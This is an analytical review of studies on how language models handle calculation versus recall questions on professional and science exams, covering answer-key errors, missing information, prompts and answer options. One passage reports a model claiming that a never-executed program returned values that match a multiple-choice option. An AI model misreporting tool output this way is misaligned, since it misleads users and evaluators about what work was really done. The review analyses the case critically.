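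One of their calculation errors is doubtful in a similar way. A Level III question asks for a private equity fund's performance fee, which is 20% of the profit above a minimum return. GPT-5 calculated $32 million, and the key gives $16 million. GPT-5's arithmetic is correct. It subtracted a minimum return of $100 million because investors get some money back after five years, whereas the key applies the minimum to the full capital for ten years and subtracts $160 million. The key also starts from a profit of $240 million without deriving it. The figures in the case give a profit of $300 million before management fees and $260 million after. With the $260 million profit and the key's own minimum return, the fee would be $20 million.

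When a model makes only 18 errors on 540 questions, a few wrong answer keys can change which topics seem to be its weak ones. Finance-trained reviewers of the 10,198 questions in *FinExam-10K* corrected 36 answer keys before the test, about one in 280. On 41 questions, all 17 models that Lin and colleagues tested still gave the same answer, which was marked wrong. The cause may be a wrong key, a cleverly designed wrong option or missing information.

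### Splitting the questions by calculation

In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (September 2025), Yao, Wang and colleagues labelled individual questions instead of relying on topics. They tested GPT-4o and two reasoning models, o1 and o3-mini, on 1,560 multiple-choice questions from the CFA Institute's mock exams for all three levels. A GPT model used a short rubric to class 374 questions as calculation and 1,186 as conceptual. The labels look reasonable, since they put calculation at 18% of Level I and 40% of its Quantitative Methods questions, close to the 22.0% and 39.5% in the December study.

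| Model | Calculation questions right | Conceptual questions right | Error gap (points) | Calculation share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 167 (44.7%) | 943 (79.5%) | +34.9 | 46% |
| o1 | 346 (92.5%) | 1,074 (90.6%) | −2.0 | 20% |
| o3-mini | 331 (88.5%) | 964 (81.3%) | −7.2 | 16% |

In Yao and colleagues' own counts, both reasoning models did better on calculation questions, although they write that all the models did better on conceptual ones. The difference is clear for o3-mini but small enough to be chance for o1 (the interval for the gap runs from about −5 to +1 points).

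GPT-4o's error rate was 35 points higher on calculation questions than on conceptual ones, and the difficulty of the exams accounts for little of this gap. Calculation questions are more common at Level II, where GPT-4o scored only 59.5% overall, but if its accuracy had depended on the level alone, the gap would have been about 4 points.

The prompt is a much better explanation. It required the choice first and then an explanation of at most 100 words, so GPT-4o had to pick a letter before writing any calculation. The reasoning models could do their working before the visible reply. In the December study, asking GPT-4o for a chain of thought raised its Level I score from 80.0% to 90.6%, or by about 57 questions. At the error rate in the table, GPT-4o would have missed about 66 of the 119 calculation questions when answering directly, so better calculation could account for the whole gain.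 The difference between GPT-4o and o1 is thus largely that o1 could do its working before answering.

Yao and colleagues' classification of the errors supports this. It covers a second run, in which the models also received passages from the CFA textbooks. GPT-4o made 428 errors in that run, 218 of them on calculation questions, but Yao and colleagues classified only 51 as calculation errors. They classified another 111 as inconsistencies, in which the explanation is right but the chosen letter is wrong. A model that chooses a letter before calculating will naturally produce such replies. The two reasoning models had three inconsistencies each. The textbook passages raised all three models' scores on conceptual questions by about 2 to 3 points, but GPT-4o's calculation score fell from 167 to 156.

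### Missing tables in later tests

At least one later test still found a gap. *RealFin* (Dai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) divided CFA-style questions by the kind of thinking they required. Five general-purpose models, including GPT-5.1-mini and Qwen3-Max, scored between 4 and 7 points lower on complex calculations than on conceptual questions. This is weak evidence because there were only 85 complex calculations and 62 conceptual questions, so a difference of 7 points is well within chance. The published percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of questions. For instance, GPT-5.1-mini's 75.23% on complex calculations would be 63.9 out of 85.

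*FinExam-10K*, published in August 2026, is much larger and draws on practice material for the CFA exams and a qualification in financial risk management. Its results show that incomplete questions can also create a false gap. About a quarter of its questions lack information needed to answer them, usually a table or the case they belonged to. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 71.7% on all the Level II questions but 93.9% on those with complete information. On complete questions, it scored 98.1% at Level I and 90.5% at Level III.

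Lin and colleagues called a question hard if at most a third of the models answered it correctly, after balancing two groups of models. Calculation questions with numerical options made up 20% of the whole test. They made up 46% of the hard questions with missing information (roughly 490 questions), but only 6% of those with complete information (roughly 22). A tester who lost the tables while copying an exam could therefore find a large error gap on calculation questions, even for models that calculate well.

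## Professional exams with calculation questions marked separately

On the finance exams, topic scores did not show whether GPT-5 was missing calculation questions, because most of the arithmetic was outside Quantitative Methods. Researchers have avoided this problem on exams in eye medicine, radiation biology, pharmacology and engineering by labelling each question by type. In the table, "other" means questions without a calculation, except in pharmacology, where problem-solving questions are compared with recall questions.

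| Exam | Calculation questions | Other questions | Models | Right on calculation | Right on other | Published test between the types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optics and refractive surgery | 44 | 90 | Seven, early 2025 | 51–84% | 69–83% | None |
| Radiation and cancer biology | 26 | 309 | GPT-3.5 | 27% | 65% | None |
| | | | GPT-4 | 58% | 83% | None |
| | | | Llama-2 | 35% | 53% | None |
| Pharmacology | 14 (problem-solving) | 44 (recall) | ChatGPT, January 2023 | 41% | 86% | None in the main article |
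| Energy management, South Korea | About 25 | About 75 | GPT-4o | 81% | 81% | None |
| Air-conditioning and refrigeration, South Korea | About 20 | About 60 | GPT-4o | 84% | 80% | None |
| Mining engineering | 100 of both types | | Eight, 2023 to 2025 | 51–79% on both types together | | Significant for GPT-4 only |

When a study reports the number of correct answers for each question type, the statistical test it left out is easy to run, and the result sometimes differs from the study's conclusion.

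### Optics and refractive surgery

Attal, Shvartz and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Assessment of Large Language Models in Optics and Refractive Surgery*, used 134 four-option questions from Israeli exams for eye specialists, translated from Hebrew. An invented example of the arithmetic in this field is to find the contact lens equivalent to a −10 dioptre glasses lens worn 12 mm in front of the eye. The contact lens power is F/(1 − dF), where F is the power of the glasses lens and d is its distance from the eye in metres, so the answer is −10/1.12, or −8.9 dioptres. Solving this requires recalling the formula, converting the millimetres to metres and handling two minus signs. One sign error gives −11.4, which an examiner might well include as a wrong option.

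The researchers typed each question into the ordinary chat window without instructions, so the models could write out their working. The p-values in the last column come from a chi-square test on the published counts.

| Model | Right with calculation | Right without calculation | Error gap (points) | p for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 37 of 44 (84%) | 75 of 90 (83%) | −0.8 | 0.91 |
| o3-mini | 32 of 44 (73%) | 75 of 90 (83%) | 10.6 | 0.15 |
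| DeepSeek R1 | 30 of 43 (70%) | 61 of 74 (82%) | 12.7 | 0.11 |
| Grok-3 | 29 of 44 (66%) | 62 of 90 (69%) | 3.0 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 26 of 44 (59%) | 66 of 90 (73%) | 14.2 | 0.095 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 22 of 42 (52%) | 63 of 90 (70%) | 17.6 | 0.049 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 22 of 43 (51%) | 60 of 74 (81%) | 29.9 | < 0.001 |

Six of the seven models did worse on calculation questions than on the others, and Attal and colleagues' abstract describes the gaps as significant for the models other than o1. But the p-values they report for calculation questions, such as 0.009 for GPT-4o, come from comparing each model with o1. That value is evidence that o1 was better than GPT-4o at calculations, not that GPT-4o was worse at calculations than at other questions. Only DeepSeek V3 has a gap between the two question types that is clearly too large for chance. Gemini's gap is just significant at the usual threshold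 of 0.05, but not at the stricter threshold for seven tests (0.05/7, or about 0.007).

The result for o1 is also uncertain. Its gap has a 95% interval from about −14 to +13 points, so the true gap could be as large as the one measured for o3-mini. Attal and colleagues describe a steady improvement in OpenAI's models, from a gap of 14 points for GPT-4o to 11 for o3-mini and none for o1. The drop from 14 to 11 is far too small to distinguish from chance. Even the 15-point difference between GPT-4o's gap and o1's has a standard error of about 11 points if the two models' answers are treated as independent. A paired analysis might estimate this difference more precisely, but it would need the results for each question.

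Images also distort the comparison. Seventeen of the 134 questions include an image and, judging by the counts, only one of these needs a calculation. A model that reads images badly therefore loses marks mostly on the questions without calculations, which makes its gap look smaller. Grok-3 got only 6 of the 17 image questions right. On text questions alone, its gap is between 8 and 12 points, depending on how it did on the one calculation question with an image, and GPT-4o's is between 15 and 19. o1's gap stays close to zero.

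*Performance of Large Language Models in the Japanese Public Health Nurse National Examination*, which reports tests run in June 2025, has a more serious version of this problem. It compares text questions with a single group of questions that have a figure or need a calculation, so a low score in that group could come from trouble with either the figures or the calculations.

### DeepSeek R1 and V3

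Comparing the two DeepSeek models is the closest these exams come to testing the effect of reasoning training. Both models come from the same developer and answered the same 117 text questions, but only R1 is a reasoning model. On the 74 questions without a calculation, R1 got 61 right and V3 got 60. On the 43 calculation questions, R1 got 30 right and V3 got 22. Calculation questions therefore account for eight of the nine additional questions R1 got right overall.

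McNemar's test would show whether eight extra calculation questions could be luck, but it requires the number that each model alone got right. Attal and colleagues don't give those numbers, though the possible results are easy to work out:

| Only R1 right | Only V3 right | p |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0.008 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.039 |
| 11 | 3 | 0.057 |

The difference is significant only if V3 got at most two questions right that R1 missed. R1 missed 13, and V3 could easily have got three of those right, even just by guessing. The result therefore suggests, but doesn't establish, that reasoning training helps with calculations.

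R1 also scored 13 points lower on calculations than on the other questions, so a reasoning model can still have a gap, although this one may be due to chance. R1 did better than V3 here, but Zhang and Graf found that V3 did far better on five-digit multiplications. Optics questions use short numbers, and much of their difficulty is in choosing a formula and getting the signs right, so a model could do well on them and still be unreliable at long multiplication.

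### Radiation biology and pharmacology

The clearest gaps come from older models. Bertschmann, Xu and colleagues published *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam* in May 2026, but they collected the models' answers between August and December 2023. They used 335 questions from a study guide for American radiation oncologists. Of these, 26 require calculations, such as how many cells survive a dose or how to divide a dose over several sessions.

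Subtracting these questions from the totals gives the scores on the other 309. GPT-3.5 got 201 of them right, GPT-4 got 257 and Llama-2 got 164. The error gaps are 38, 25 and 18 points, respectively.

The abstract states that the models did worse on calculations but that the differences "were not statistically significant". That remark seems to refer to differences between the models, because in the results it follows a comparison of their scores on the 26 calculation questions, and the only tests in the methods compare models with each other. The gap between calculation questions and other questions is well supported for the two GPT models, with Fisher's exact test giving p < 0.001 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.003 for GPT-4. For Llama-2 the gap is smaller and p is about 0.1, but this is no sign of skill at arithmetic, since it got only 9 of the 26 calculation questions right and not many more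 than half of the others.

Bertschmann and colleagues asked every question five times, but the calculation scores come from the first attempt. GPT-3.5 changed its answer to between a fifth and a third of the questions from one attempt to the next, so its result of 7 out of 26 might have been somewhat different on another attempt. Its total score varied only between 201 and 208.

An even wider gap appears in Choi (2023), in *Assessment of the capacity of ChatGPT as a self-learning tool*. The test covered 78 pharmacology questions from an exam for Korean medical students, which Choi translated into English and labelled as recall, interpretation or problem-solving. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, answered each question four times, with a different prompt each time. One prompt asked only for the answer, and the others also asked for an explanation, then references, then passages from those references.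 ChatGPT was right in 86.4% of its answers to recall questions, 77.5% for interpretation and 41.1% for problem-solving. (The article's discussion gives the last figure as 45%.)

Problem-solving is a broader category than calculation. Choi found 24 explanations with faulty reasoning, and the faults included overlooked clues in the question as well as mistakes in arithmetic and unit conversion. Choi doesn't count these separately, so it is unclear how many were numerical.

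The 41.1% is 23 right answers out of 56, from 14 questions that ChatGPT answered four times each. The uncertainty in this figure depends on how often the four answers to a question agreed. If they were no more alike than answers to different questions, the standard error would be √(0.411 × 0.589/56), or 6.6 percentage points, and the 95% interval would run from 28% to 54%. If the four answers were always all right or all wrong, there would be only 14 independent answers, so the standard error would double to 13.1 points and the interval would run from 15% to 67%.

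The truth lies between these extremes. Statisticians measure the agreement with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. With n questions and K answers to each, the answers are worth as much as

nK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Choi reports that ChatGPT was right all four times on 49 of the 78 questions, wrong all four times on 11, and mixed on 18. Together with the overall accuracy of 76.0%, this puts ρ between about 0.61 and 0.68. At 0.65, the 56 answers are worth 56/2.95, or about 19 independent answers, and the interval runs from roughly 19% to 63%. This assumes that the problem-solving questions had the same correlation as the whole exam, which may not be true.

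The repeated prompts make the results look much more precise than they are, but they did not create the gap between recall and problem-solving. Even if each question counts only once, the interval for the gap runs from 18 to 73 points. A simpler check is to use only the longest of the four prompts. With that prompt, ChatGPT got 36 of 44 recall questions and 5 of 14 problem-solving questions right (Fisher's test, p ≈ 0.002).

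### Building equipment

*Performance evaluation of GPT-4o on South Korean national exams* (Choi, Lee and Kim, 2025; a different Choi) reports no such gap. The researchers ran GPT-4o five times on two exams for people who maintain boilers, air-conditioning and similar equipment. In the energy management exam, it scored 81% both on questions with calculation and on those without. In the air-conditioning and refrigeration exam, it scored 84% on questions with calculation and 80% on those without.

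Some of the calculations take several steps. One question asks for the efficiency of a boiler, which means finding the energy in the steam and the energy in the fuel, converting units, and dividing the first by the second. GPT-4o did all of this correctly.

The exams are too small to support Choi and colleagues' firm conclusion that accuracy didn't depend on the type of question. Calculation questions make up about a quarter of each exam, which is around 20 of the 80 questions on the air-conditioning exam. On that exam, the interval for the accuracy gap between calculation questions and the rest runs from about −23 to +15 points, so GPT-4o could have had a gap as large as the one it had in optics. Running the exams five times hardly narrows the interval, because GPT-4o gave the same answer every time to 162 of the 180 questions.

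The figures for the energy management exam are also inconsistent. Choi and colleagues classified 32 of GPT-4o's wrong answers as reasoning errors and write that all reasoning errors were on calculation questions. If the exam had 25 such questions, GPT-4o answered them 125 times over five runs, and 32 errors would mean an accuracy of at most 74%, not 81%. GPT-4o could have scored 81% on both types of question only if at least 33 of the 100 questions needed a calculation. If only 25 did, it scored at least 8 points lower on those than on the rest. The figures for the other exam are consistent.

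Leaving out the questions about South Korean law would raise GPT-4o's accuracy on questions without calculations by only about 2 points, so they could have hidden only a small gap between the two types. The two exams had 16 legal questions, and GPT-4o got 68% of them right. One of its errors was on how much notice the government must give before restricting energy use.

Better arithmetic would not have fixed one of GPT-4o's calculation errors. The question was how much air a room needs. The usual method counts only sensible heat, which changes the temperature of the air, but the question also gave the latent heat, which is carried by moisture. GPT-4o added the two in all five runs, then used the correct airflow formula and made no mistakes in arithmetic or unit conversion. In the terms used for word problems, this is a planning error rather than an execution error. The reasoning model o1-preview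 left out the latent heat and got the answer right. It also correctly answered two other questions that GPT-4o had missed in every run.

### Mining engineering

Arranz (2026), in *Human-Referenced Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested questions on remembering and understanding against questions on applying and analysing. The 100 questions come from an introductory course at the University of the Philippines and had never been published. The applying and analysing group includes numerical problems, but also questions that require a judgement about a described situation. Eight models answered each question three times, and Arranz scored each model's most common answer.

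| Model | Right answers out of 100 | p for the link with question type |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 | 51 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4 | 65 | 0.035 |
| GPT-4o | 66 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 67 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 77 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5 | 79 | 0.98 |

GPT-4 is the only exception, and the evidence for it is weak. The significance threshold corrected for eight tests is about 0.006, and GPT-4's p-value of 0.035 is well above that. Arranz advises caution for this reason, but also writes that the result strongly indicates a limitation that later versions overcame. The scores give little support to that reading, since GPT-4o got only one more question right than GPT-4. Arranz also doesn't say which kind of question GPT-4 did worse on.

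Arranz acknowledges that the seven other results don't show that the models were equally good at both types. Even if the 100 questions were split evenly between the two types, the interval for GPT-5's gap would extend about 16 points in each direction. Gemini 1.0 has one of the highest p-values but got only half the questions right, so it was probably about equally weak at both types.

Surprisingly, the prompt didn't produce a wider gap. It read "Give the letter of the answer to all of the following questions", which discourages written working. On the finance exams, GPT-4o did much worse on calculation questions when it had to choose a letter before explaining. Questions labelled "applying and analysing" don't necessarily involve arithmetic, so perhaps few of the mining questions in the second group needed much of it.

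### Quantitative subjects that newer models still miss

The most recent models in these comparisons date from September 2025. Other tests of recent models report scores by subject but don't separate calculation questions from the rest, so they can't show a gap between calculation and recall. They do show where some of the remaining errors are.

In specialist exams, models often score lowest in a non-numerical subject. Kadoya, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the capability of large language models in radiotherapy*, tested five models on Japanese exams from 2020 to 2023. On the exam for medical physicists, GPT-5 averaged 95% in statistics (based on only 17 questions), 92% in the physics of radiation therapy, 76% in the physics of nuclear medicine and 65% in laws and ethics.

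Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,500 new master's-level questions in applied mathematics, each with three options, for *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*. The table gives the results for the three commercial models they tested.

| Subject | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 99.1% | 98.3% | 92.6% |
| Python programming | 94.4% | 99.0% | 92.3% |
| Linear algebra | 91.5% | 93.9% | 82.6% |
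| Optimisation | 89.6% | 84.1% | 83.2% |
| Vector calculus | 77.9% | 80.7% | 83.5% |
| All questions | 90.6% | 90.9% | 86.5% |

GPT-5 and Claude did clearly worst in vector calculus, which deals with functions of several variables. With three options, 77.9% is only about 67% after the correction for guessing. One published question asks for the gradient of

f = sin x₁ sin x₃ + x₂² − cos x₁ sin x₂

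at the point (0, 0, π/2). The gradient lists how fast f changes in each of the three directions. The first entry is cos x₁ sin x₃ + sin x₁ sin x₂, which equals 1 at this point. The second is 2x₂ − cos x₁ cos x₂, or −1, and the third is sin x₁ cos x₃, or 0. The answer is (1, −1, 0). There is almost no arithmetic in this, but there are several derivatives to take and many signs to keep right. When Raimondi and colleagues read the models' wrong answers, many of the errors in this subject were wrong signs, wrong derivatives and failures to apply the chain rule, which gives the derivative of one function inside another. They don't say how many there were of each.

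The required format may have made these errors more likely. The commercial models had to reply with only an option number, and any other text counted as a wrong answer. Raimondi and colleagues don't report how much GPT-5 reasoned before replying. Qwen3 30B, a small open model that GPT-5 beat in the other four subjects, scored 78.6% in vector calculus, slightly more than GPT-5. That is hard to explain if GPT-5 worked through every derivative, unless some of the answer keys are wrong.

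The researchers looked for wrong answer keys by reviewing questions that several models missed, and they corrected or removed the faulty ones. They used the same eight models for this check as for the final scores. A mistake that only a few models could detect might therefore have survived, and removing questions that models missed could have raised the scores slightly.

Scores were lower on statistics exams, although the models were newer. In *Beyond Accuracy*, McGee, Smith and Cabrera (2026) tested 15 models on 73 multiple-choice questions from a high-school exam, a test of concepts for college students and an exam for doctoral students. Grok 4.3 did best with 57 right answers (78.1%), followed by Gemini 3.1 (76.7%) and GPT-5.4 (74.0%). McGee and colleagues suggest that statistics requires reasoning under uncertainty and telling similar concepts apart, as well as picking the most plausible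 wording.

The way McGee and colleagues ran the exams accounts for at least some of the errors. The models received one question at a time, and up to seven of the scored questions from the high-school exam depend on the result of an earlier question that the prompt did not include. Grok 4.3 missed four questions on that exam. If all four were of this kind, leaving them out would raise its overall score to 57 out of 69, or about 83%. Another 24 of the 73 questions require reading an image, often a graph, and they don't report separate scores for those. After noticing questions on which at most one model agreed with the answer key, they also found two wrong answers in the high-school exam's key and corrected them before scoring.

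The models also differed in how often they gave no answer, which counted as an error. GPT-5 got 49 questions right and 7 wrong, but it reached no conclusion on 14 and gave no reply to 3. Its official score is 67.1%, well below Grok 4.3's, although it was right on 87.5% of the questions it answered. Grok 4.3 answered every question, including any that could not be answered from the information given.

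## The same atmospheric science calculations with and without answer options

The models could see the answer options on all the professional exams above. Measuring how much the options help with calculation requires giving the same problems again without them. Removing the options from the UK medical exam widened its error gap, but few of its questions involved arithmetic. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on 670 calculation problems in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right option on 94.5% of the problems, but without options it computed the right answer to only 60.0%. The options explain part of that difference, and faulty questions explain much of the rest.

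### Two ways of answering 670 problems

Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) based the problems in *AtmosSci-Bench* on graduate textbooks and exam papers on the atmosphere, the oceans, geophysics and hydrology. They turned 67 problems into templates by replacing the numbers with variables, then filled in each template with ten sets of values. Where a textbook problem had several parts, they merged the parts into one question, so a single answer option can list several quantities.

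A program calculates the right answer, then makes three wrong options by repeating the calculation with two variables swapped, one variable altered, or new values for all of them. If none of these gives a plausible result, it multiplies the right answer by numbers such as 2, 3 and 4.

In option mode, the model saw all four options and returned a letter. In code mode, it saw only the problem and wrote a short Python program, which the testers executed. A result counted as right if it was within 5% of the key, and a problem with several quantities counted as right only if every quantity was. Ran and colleagues tested three models in both modes. For the other three in the table, they took the option scores from Li and colleagues. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 reasoned at length before answering.

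| Model | Right option | Right option, corrected for guessing | Computed, within 5% | Computed, within 20% | Corrected gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 60.0% | 61.9% | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88.5% | 84.7% | 53.0% | 55.7% | 29.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 43.3% | 45.8% | 38.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 49.6% | 53.0% | 20.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.3% | 51.1% | 27.2% | 29.6% | 21.5 |
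| Qwen-2.5-72B | 57.0% | 42.7% | 19.3% | 21.9% | 20.8 |

GPT-5.5 scored 80.1% with answer options and 49.6% without them, a gap of 30.5 points. The usual correction for chance lowers the score with options to (0.801 − 0.25)/0.75, or 73.5%, which reduces the gap to 23.9 points. The 5% tolerance for computed answers might also be too strict, so Ran and colleagues rescored them at 20%. That raised GPT-5.5's score without options to 53.0%, which is 20.5 points below the corrected score with options.

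The wider tolerance added only 1.9 to 3.4 points to each model's score, so most of the wrong results were far from the answer key. Arithmetic slips can't explain them, because Python did the arithmetic. Each must have come from a misread problem, a wrongly written calculation or an error in the key.

### Faulty questions widened the gap

Ran and colleagues used language models to look for faulty templates. They flagged a template only if two models called it flawed and two models that solved it without seeing the answer key either agreed on a different answer or disagreed with each other. They flagged 21 of the 67 templates this way. Two of these had correct keys in a different unit, which left 19 faulty templates, or 190 problems. On nine of the 19, the two solvers agreed on a different answer from the key. On the other ten, the solvers gave different answers from each other, which suggests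 that the wording allows more than one reading.

The next table separates the sound problems from the faulty ones for the three models with complete results. The figures for the faulty problems follow from the published percentages by subtraction.

| Model | Right option, 480 sound problems | Computed within 5%, 480 sound problems | Keyed option, 190 faulty problems | Computed result matches key, 190 faulty problems |
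|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 78.3% | 89% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.8% | 66.0% | 66% | 8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 90.0% | 57.7% | 83% | 7% |

On the faulty problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never computed the keyed answer without options, but chose it nine times in ten when options were given. This can be legitimate, because the options in an ambiguous question can show which reading the examiner intended, and a competent person would use them the same way. But when the key is wrong, a model gets a mark for choosing the wrong answer and loses it for computing the correct one.

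Without the faulty questions, the corrected gap at 20% tolerance is 15.5 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 12.1 for GPT-5.5 and 26.7 for DeepSeek-V4-flash. Faulty questions therefore accounted for between 30% and 50% of the original gap for these models. Some faulty questions may remain in the sound set, because a template was rejected only if it met strict criteria.

These gaps are also less precise than a sample of 480 problems suggests, because the problems come from only 48 templates. If GPT-5.5's results on the ten versions of a template were independent, its gap would have a margin of error of about 4 points. If it always got all ten right or all ten wrong, the margin would be about 13 points and the gap could be zero. The other two models' gaps would be larger than their margins of error even then. Both margins for GPT-5.5 assume that it rarely computes the right answer and then picks the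 wrong letter.

### How options rescue a wrong calculation

One way is to pick the nearest number. A textbook problem that Ran and colleagues used elsewhere in their study shows how far off a calculation can be and still lead to the right option. Air flows towards the centre of a cyclone at 3 metres per second, 500 km from the centre, in a layer 1 km deep. How fast does the air rise? It enters a cylinder through the side, which has an area of 2πRh, and leaves through the top, which has an area of πR². The two flows must be equal, so

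w = 2uh/R = 2 × 3 × 1,000/500,000 = 0.012 metres per second.

Eleven of the 16 model settings tested left out the factor of two in at least one run and got 0.006, half the right answer. This problem had no options. If it had included wrong options made by multiplying the right answer by 2, 3 and 4, the list would have been 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. A model that got 0.006 and chose the nearest option, 0.012, would have been marked correct. A model might also choose 0.012 without calculating anything, because the other three numbers are multiples of it.

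Ran and colleagues saw models pick the nearest number on the 670 problems. When a model's program gave a result that was far off, its reply in option mode often contained the same wrong value, followed by the closest option. In the clearest cases, the model wrote that its value was not on the list. They don't report how often this happened. The nearest option isn't always correct. GPT-4o also chose the option closest to its result on the MMLU-Pro question about a lens, and got the question wrong.

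A model can also work back from the options. Ran and colleagues found a likely case among the replies that Li and colleagues had published. The problem concerns the rate at which soil absorbs rain, which starts high and falls towards a constant. Horton's equation describes it as

f(t) = f_c + (f_0 − f_c)e^(−kt)

where f_0 is the initial rate, f_c is the final rate and k sets how quickly the rate falls. The question asks for the rate after two hours and after five hours, and for the total volume absorbed. The right option gives 3.87, 1.515 and 7.387. These numbers fit an initial rate of 8, a final rate of 0.5 and a k of 0.4 per hour, since 0.5 + 7.5e^(−0.8) = 3.87.

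The model wrote a program with the formula reversed. With those values, the program would have given 8 − 7.5e^(−0.8) = 4.63 for the rate after two hours, and a higher rate after five. The program never ran, but the model reported that it had returned 3.87, 1.515 and 7.387. The reply doesn't show where these numbers came from, but all three were in the option list. The model chose the matching option, and the scoring counted the answer as correct.

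In the same problem, one answer letter covers several quantities. Suppose a model gets each of three quantities right 80% of the time, independently. It will get at least one right 99% of the time, which is enough to find the right letter if the options differ in every quantity. It will get all three right only 51% of the time, so in code mode, where all three must be right, it would fail nearly half of these problems. Part of the measured gap therefore comes from stricter marking of multi-part questions.

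Elimination can help too. Anyone who knows that soil absorbs water more slowly as it gets wetter can reject an option in which the rate rises, without using Horton's equation.

### When the nearest number is wrong

Options can also lower scores. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) tested five models, from GPT-4o to a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, on 300 GSM8K word problems. People checked the working as well as the final choice. In the multiple-choice version, each problem had five options, the last being "Something else". The wrong numbers included one 5% off and one 20% off.

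The checkers found some right choices with wrong working. Some were guesses, occasionally made before the model wrote any working. Others were near misses, where the result was slightly wrong but still closest to the right option. Near misses made up only about 1% of the faulty replies from Gemma 7B, a small Google model. This is unsurprising, because a wrong option was only 5% away and a small error can easily lead to it. The options in AtmosSci-Bench can be much further apart.

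In one condition, "Something else" was always the right answer. GPT-3.5's working was correct on 80.0% of these problems, but it chose "Something else" on only 16.7%. Models in this condition often chose the listed number closest to their result, which on other tests can lead to the right answer after a wrong calculation. GPT-4o's working was correct on 92.7% of the problems, but it chose "Something else" on 97.7%, so at least 15 of its 293 right choices followed faulty working. A wrong result usually matches none of the listed numbers, so "Something else" looks right even after a faulty calculation.

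Across the three ways of placing the right answer, short written answers scored significantly higher than multiple choice in eight of 15 comparisons and significantly lower in two. The effect of options therefore depends on how the tester writes them. The number of options also matters. When "Something else" was never the right answer, GPT-3.5 chose correctly on 83.7% of the problems when given five options and 71.7% when given eleven, while the accuracy of its working barely changed (80.7% and 79.0%).

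### The burden of writing a program

Code mode hid the options but also required a working program, so a model that calculates well but programs badly would lose marks for its programming. The best control would be a third run on the same 670 problems, with the options hidden and the answer written in prose. Ran and colleagues did not do this, but they compared programs with prose on AtmosCoder-Bench, their own set of 436 textbook problems.

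Six model settings answered the 436 problems both with programs and in prose, and each setting's two scores differed by at most about 3 points. GPT-5.5 without reasoning got 90.8% with programs and 88.1% in prose, and DeepSeek-V4-flash without reasoning got 81.7% and 83.1%. Programming is therefore unlikely to explain these two models' gaps of 12 and 27 points on the sound problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only with programs, so the same check isn't possible for it.

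A program can make a calculation easier. One problem is to find the diameter of a particle with two electric charges that moves through air, in an electric field, as readily as a 100-nanometre particle with one charge. The unknown diameter appears on both sides of the equation, so it has to be found by repeated approximation. In one run where it answered in prose, GPT-5.5 without reasoning stopped after one pass and gave 178.7 nanometres. A program can repeat the step until the value settles at about 151.5 nanometres.

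Small models have more trouble writing working programs. Qwen-3.5-9B's score fell from 63.4% to 52.7% when the prompt told it to return only code, without first working through the problem in prose. The formulas in its failed programs were sometimes correct, but many of the programs failed because the model left out the default input values that the instructions required. Ran and colleagues therefore treat the measured gap for the weakest models as an upper limit on the effect of answer options.

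In option mode with reasoning switched on, DeepSeek-V4-flash often used up its reply limit before giving a letter. Ran and colleagues left those results out of both modes instead of counting them as errors.

### Up to 97.6% on a cleaner set

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.0% on AtmosCoder-Bench by writing programs, so its 60.0% doesn't necessarily mean that it gets two in five atmospheric science calculations wrong. GPT-5.5 scored 97.6% with reasoning and 90.8% without. Strong models can evidently do this kind of calculation when the question is clear and the answer key is right.

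The selection of problems probably raised these scores somewhat. Each answer had to match the textbook's. If the book gave none, three models from different developers had to agree on an answer before an expert checked it. Two of the three were GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so a problem that either of them could not solve could not enter the set this way. Memorised answers explain little of the result. On 346 problems whose numbers could be changed, GPT-5.5 with reasoning solved 99.4% of the originals and 98.0% of the new versions.

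Ran and colleagues conclude that the main weakness left in the strongest models is judgement about when a standard method does not apply. To test this, they changed one condition in each of 67 problems so that the usual method would give a wrong answer. In one of these traps, two balls 4 cm wide start with their centres 8 cm apart on a frictionless surface at 43° north, and someone pushes them straight at each other. The Earth's rotation makes each ball curve slightly, and the question is how fast they must move to just miss. The usual method assumes a small deflection and a meeting at the midpoint, which gives

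v = fS²/4d

where S is the starting distance, d is the width of a ball and f depends on the latitude. This works when the balls start far apart. Here they are so large for the distance between them that the approximation fails, and the exact result is

v = f(S² − d²)/4d

which is a quarter lower. In 18 of 27 runs, the models gave the answer from the usual method. Only five runs were right.

The overall results support the conclusion less strongly, at least for the best models. GPT-5.5 with reasoning solved 98.0% of the original problems and 96.0% of the traps. It failed 3% of the traps whose originals it had solved, and the corresponding figure for Qwen-3.5-9B without reasoning was 36%. Ran and colleagues note that their test favours strong models, because GPT-5.5 proposed 62 of the 67 traps and each one had to be solvable by a leading model. The evidence is stronger for traps like the one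 with the balls, which push an approximation outside its valid range. Across nine model settings, only 42% of attempts at these traps succeeded.

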